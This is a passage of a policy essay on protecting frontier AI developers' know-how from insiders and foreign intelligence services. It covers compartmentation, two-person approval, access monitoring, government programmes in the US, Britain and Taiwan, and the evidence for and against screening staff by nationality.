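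Real checks may be much less accurate. In 2003 a committee of the US National Research Council worked through a similar example for polygraph tests, with ten spies among 10,000 employees. A test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also have failed about 1,600 honest people. A failed check can justify a discreet second look at an employee, but hardly dismissal.

### Compartmentation

Compartmentation means giving each person access only to the information their work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it the central principle for protecting know-how. It starts at level 2 as a habit of not sharing everything with everyone. At level 3 the company keeps a list of who belongs to each compartment, and software enforces that list. At level 4 each compartment has its own encryption keys, and at level 5 nobody works in two of the most sensitive compartments at once.

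A fictional example illustrates the need to share only the information each person's work requires. A developer has found a much cheaper way to train models, and Dr. Chen, who works on the training data, wants to know how the method depends on the mix of data. A colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. A foreign intelligence service now has to compromise only one of those people to obtain something worth hundreds of millions of dollars in saved computing. The colleague could instead have told her only which kinds of data to prioritise.

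Compartmentation limits what a recruited insider can take, though it doesn't prevent recruitment. It is one of the few measures that still work if a foreign state has placed a well-trained agent who passes every check.

Compartmentalization limits staff to the information they need for their own work. Its main drawback is that it can slow research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, faced this problem. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted strict compartments, but Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, held a regular colloquium where scientists could discuss each other's work. This openness probably sped up work on the bomb, but it also made it easier for Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the laboratory, to get the information he passed to the Soviet Union.

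Compartments can also make the loss of staff more damaging to a company. *AI Security Priorities* warns that overly strict personnel security creates single points of failure, people whose departure would halt the work. The company therefore needs a few trusted deputies in each compartment, even though every deputy is another person a foreign service could recruit.

### Approval by two people

Under a two-person rule, nobody can carry out certain actions alone. An engineer who asks to copy the model weights, for example, must wait until another authorised person approves. RAND's level 3 controls on access to weights include approval by several people. The rule can also protect training data, because an engineer would need someone else's agreement to replace files after the team had checked them.

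If the developer in the illustration chose both people at random from its staff, the chance that both were agents would be less than one in a million. In practice, an agent will pick a friend or a busy colleague who approves requests without reading them. The system should therefore choose the approver from people who understand the work well enough to notice an odd request.

The approval rule adds little work when it covers only rare actions. If it applied to every change in a large codebase, staff would soon approve everything without checking it. The rule also cannot protect information that people remember.

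At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also require people with powerful access to take holidays and rotate jobs, a measure banks have long used against fraud. A colleague then sometimes does their work and may find something they have been hiding.

### Monitoring unusual access

Monitoring software learns what an employee normally does and flags departures from it, such as a large download from another team's project. It is well suited to detecting bulk copying like Ding's, if someone checks the alerts. It is less reliable for researchers whose work changes often, because starting a new project changes an engineer's activity in much the same way as starting to work for a foreign intelligence service.

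File records might reveal preparations for hiding a microphone behind a television, though not the microphone itself. According to a court filing, Abdulrahman Alfozan used an internal AI tool at OpenAI to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and also tried to find out which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. A security team could search the records of such a tool for questions unrelated to a person's job.

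Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an AI assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal compartmented material to someone who isn't authorized to see it. To prevent this, the company has to limit the assistant to what each user is allowed to read, which makes it less useful.

At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would have a company combine records of building entry, travel, meetings and communications, and plant slightly different versions of sensitive documents so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. The altered copies could mislead honest researchers unless the differences are harmless. The wider surveillance would also expose anyone talking to a regulator or a journalist about a safety problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that level 4 involves major trade-offs and leave each company to decide whether its secrets justify them.

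### Reporting an approach

A company depends on its staff to report suspicious offers, and they will do so only if reporting seems safer than keeping quiet. For an engineer who ignored a strange message on LinkedIn, a named contact and a quick reply may be enough. Reporting is much harder for someone whose parents have had a visit from the police in another country. If the company responds by withdrawing that person's access, it may end their career, and an engineer on an employer-sponsored visa could also lose the right to stay in the country.

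At level 4, staff with the most sensitive access must disclose every relationship that could expose them to coercion. The company will learn something useful from this rule only if staff expect help after they disclose. A developer could promise to keep paying anyone who reports pressure, move them temporarily to less sensitive work, and provide a lawyer who represents the employee rather than the company. This would cost far less than a failed training run. It would also reduce a foreign intelligence service's leverage, which depends on the victim having nobody to tell.

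The company cannot protect relatives abroad. It may have to ask its own government for help, and some victims will reasonably fear that involving a government would make things worse for their families.

### Speed and secrecy at OpenAI

In November 2026, The Indian Express carried a Reuters account of how widely OpenAI had shared information among its staff. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on the code-hosting site GitHub and the messaging service Slack.

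The five said that some employees had been raising concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote of AI leaders that "it is more important to them to move fast than to be secure".

OpenAI replied that it is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither the model weights nor critical details of the models. It has also restricted access to sensitive research. One of Reuters' sources said that the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security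 work in August.

The two accounts are compatible. OpenAI did not deny that access to the shared repository was broad, but said that the most valuable material was elsewhere. An earlier incident suggests that all employees could once read some valuable material. In 2023 a hacker stole details about GPT-4, then the company's best model, and OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

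Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, had written an internal memo that year about the danger of Chinese infiltration, and he shared it with some board members after the break-in. He said in 2024 that the company had formally warned him for sharing it. OpenAI has said that his concerns did not lead to his departure. Whoever is right, such a dispute probably discourages other employees from reporting security weaknesses.

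Broad access also makes hacking more damaging. The security firm Hacktron AI said three of its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 and reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

Companies have a commercial reason to spend too little on secrecy. If security measures delay a developer's work by a month, the developer bears the whole cost, while much of the harm from a theft by a foreign state falls on the rest of the country. *AI Security Priorities* proposes public money for security and minimum standards for every developer, so that companies do not fall behind by being careful. But a national standard would not bind competitors abroad.

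### What the American government offers

The main federal offer of help is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, testing a company's defences, protecting data centres and "assisting with personnel vetting".

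The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* that participation is voluntary. The memorandum sets no minimum standard of vetting for developers and does not specify which employees the agencies would check or what would count as failing. It also creates no legal rights. An employee who lost a job after a confidential warning from an agency might never learn its contents, and so could not correct a mistake. The screening illustration suggests that such mistakes would be common.

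A company in a dispute with the government over the use of its AI may also hesitate to let the government judge its staff, however useful the government's records are. The same memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, which include a ban on suppliers disabling AI systems that the military relies on. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, connect this to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

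In February 2023 the Justice and Commerce Departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to keep sensitive American technology from hostile states. The strike force coordinated the case against Ding, but the government has reportedly disbanded it.

On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, which Attorney General Todd Blanche had created by a memorandum of 13 October. It will coordinate the department's criminal and civil AI cases, resolve overlaps between investigations and recommend priorities, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Its members include the FBI and the National Security Division. If the task force asks, prosecutors are to notify it when they open an AI-related investigation and again before they bring charges. They can skip this in an emergency, according to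 ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

The task force only partly replaces the strike force, which concentrated on sensitive technology reaching hostile states. The task force deals with the misuse of AI by anyone, including ordinary fraudsters. Better coordination might have helped in the Ding case, where prosecutors failed to connect his theft to his later dealings with Chinese state bodies. But prosecutors usually get involved after the secrets have been taken, and neither body vets people or gives worried engineers someone to contact.

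### Britain and Taiwan

Britain combines free advice with compulsory screening in universities. The National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5, runs a campaign called Think Before You Link, with an app that helps people recognise fake professional profiles. In October 2023 MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, said Chinese agents had secretly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. The campaign puts almost no burden on honest users, but nobody outside government can tell how many recruitments it has prevented.

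Under Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme, many foreign researchers and postgraduate students need government clearance before they work on certain sensitive subjects. Citizens of the European Union, the United States, Japan, South Korea and several other countries are exempt. The government judges other applicants on their own records, so universities do not have to assess an applicant's ties to a foreign army themselves.

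Since 2022, Taiwanese law has required people who work on designated core technologies with substantial government funding to get approval before visiting China. The requirement can last for three years after they leave the work, and offenders face fines of up to NT$10 million (roughly $300,000). The law is public and much narrower than China's reported controls on its AI staff, since it covers only travel to China.

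### The case for and against screening by nationality

Officials who favour closer checks on citizens of particular countries argue that an engineer can be entirely loyal to an employer and still be unable to refuse Beijing's demands, because China's intelligence law and relatives at home give the government leverage. In July 2020 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said that nearly half of its almost 5,000 active counterintelligence cases concerned China. He also said that Chinese agents who could not find a man they wanted had told his family in the United States that he could either return to China or kill himself. Beijing says that its campaign to bring people back from abroad pursues criminal suspects.

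Numbers can make the case for screening only the rival state's citizens look strong. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 employees in the screening illustration are citizens of that state, and that four of the five agents are among them. Checking only those 1,000 would catch about three agents and flag about 20 honest people, while checking everyone would catch four and flag about 100. A security team with little time could properly investigate the smaller number of people flagged.

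The result depends on the assumption that most agents come from one group, and a foreign service can change that. If the service learned of the policy and recruited elsewhere, so that only one of its next five agents was a citizen of the rival state, the same check would catch fewer than one agent on average. Chinese intelligence has already recruited foreigners, including Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean, and Mallory, an American. Even under the original assumption, 996 of the 1,000 people in the group are innocent.

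Nationality is also a poor measure of how easily a foreign government can coerce someone. RAND cites a press report that Russia had forced Ukrainians to spy by threatening to kill their families, and a ban on Russian citizens would not have excluded them. An American whose parents-in-law live in Moscow may be easier to coerce than a Chinese engineer whose whole family has moved to California.

American law also limits the practice. Employers generally may not reject people because of their national origin. They also may not reject citizens, refugees or many permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would restrict some know-how to people cleared by a single country, such as cleared "U.S. persons", which they note might require coordination with the government. Such a rule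 is easier to defend for 50 people working on one extremely sensitive project than for an entire company.

A fairer method would be to ask everyone with sensitive access, whatever their citizenship, whether a hostile government could put pressure on someone close to them. Immigrants would still answer yes more often, so the burden would remain unequal. But the company would be checking for leverage directly, and it could offer help to people who answer yes instead of only treating them with suspicion.

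### The China Initiative

The United States has already tried a campaign focused on one country, the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade secret theft. It had some successes. Juries convicted the intelligence officer Xu Yanjun and, in 2021, the chemist You Xiaorong, who had stolen formulas for drink can linings to benefit a Chinese company and the Chinese government.

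Many other cases involved academics who had allegedly hidden Chinese appointments or funding, and several of these cases failed. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, lost his job before a judge acquitted him in September 2021. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later, after learning that he had probably not been required to disclose the ties.

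In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases under the programme, with more than 150 defendants. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. The low conviction rate makes the prosecutions look less successful than they were, because some cases were still pending and many defendants were in China, beyond the reach of American courts. But only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, so the prosecutions were a poor match for the programme's stated purpose.

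The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its National Security Division, said he had found no evidence that prejudice had driven decisions. But he accepted that grouping the cases under one name had given the harmful impression that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. In September 2024 the House of Representatives voted to revive a similar programme, but the bill did not become law.

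### Whether suspicion drives talent away

The best-known evidence comes from *Caught in the crossfire*, a 2023 study by Yu Xie and colleagues in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin who had permanent or tenure-track posts at American universities, mostly in the last months of the China Initiative. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying for them. Yet 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

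Frightened people may have been more likely to answer the survey, and thinking about leaving is much easier than going, so Xie and colleagues also traced the addresses that scientists gave on their papers. About 900 scientists of Chinese origin moved abroad from the United States in 2010, and about 2,600 did in 2021. The share who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from roughly half to two thirds. This increase doesn't establish that the China Initiative was the main reason people left, because departures were already rising before 2018, Chinese universities were offering better jobs, and the pandemic disrupted people's plans.

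Later studies provide stronger evidence because they used comparison groups. In *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues found that as tensions grew, students of Chinese ethnicity became 16% less likely to start a doctorate in the United States than comparable students. Those who did come became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. Many chose other English-speaking countries, so better conditions in China cannot be the whole explanation. Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) studied more than 113,000 American life scientists around the time the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties. Those who had worked with Chinese partners became less productive than those with partners elsewhere. Both studies measure the effects of wider political tension as well as investigations, and neither covers industrial AI research.

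Evidence about AI researchers is more reassuring for the United States. Most of the China-educated researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed from 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025, despite the China Initiative. But they had already settled in the country, and suspicion may have done more to deter younger people from coming.

A company's public statements can contribute to a researcher's decision to leave, even when the company has accused nobody. In October 2025 the physicist Yao Shunyu said that Anthropic's public statements about China, which he considered hostile, accounted for about 40% of his decision to leave for Google DeepMind. The country did not lose him, since Google DeepMind is also American-owned, but Anthropic did. He was speaking only for himself.

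Governments acting on suspicion have occasionally driven a scientist to a rival country that needed him. Qian Xuesen was a leading rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology when the American government withdrew his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. It kept him under restrictions for five years, then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. He might have returned anyway, but he had lived in the United States since 1935 and had applied for citizenship.

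Suspicion can therefore cause some of the loss it is meant to prevent, though nobody has measured this effect in AI. The harm depends partly on where people go. Suppose the developer in the illustration singles out its 1,000 employees from the rival state, and this leads 3% of them to resign. It has lost 30 people to catch about three agents. The country loses little if all 30 join American competitors, but if even five go to the rival state, they lawfully carry in their heads much of the know-how that the agents might have been sent to collect.
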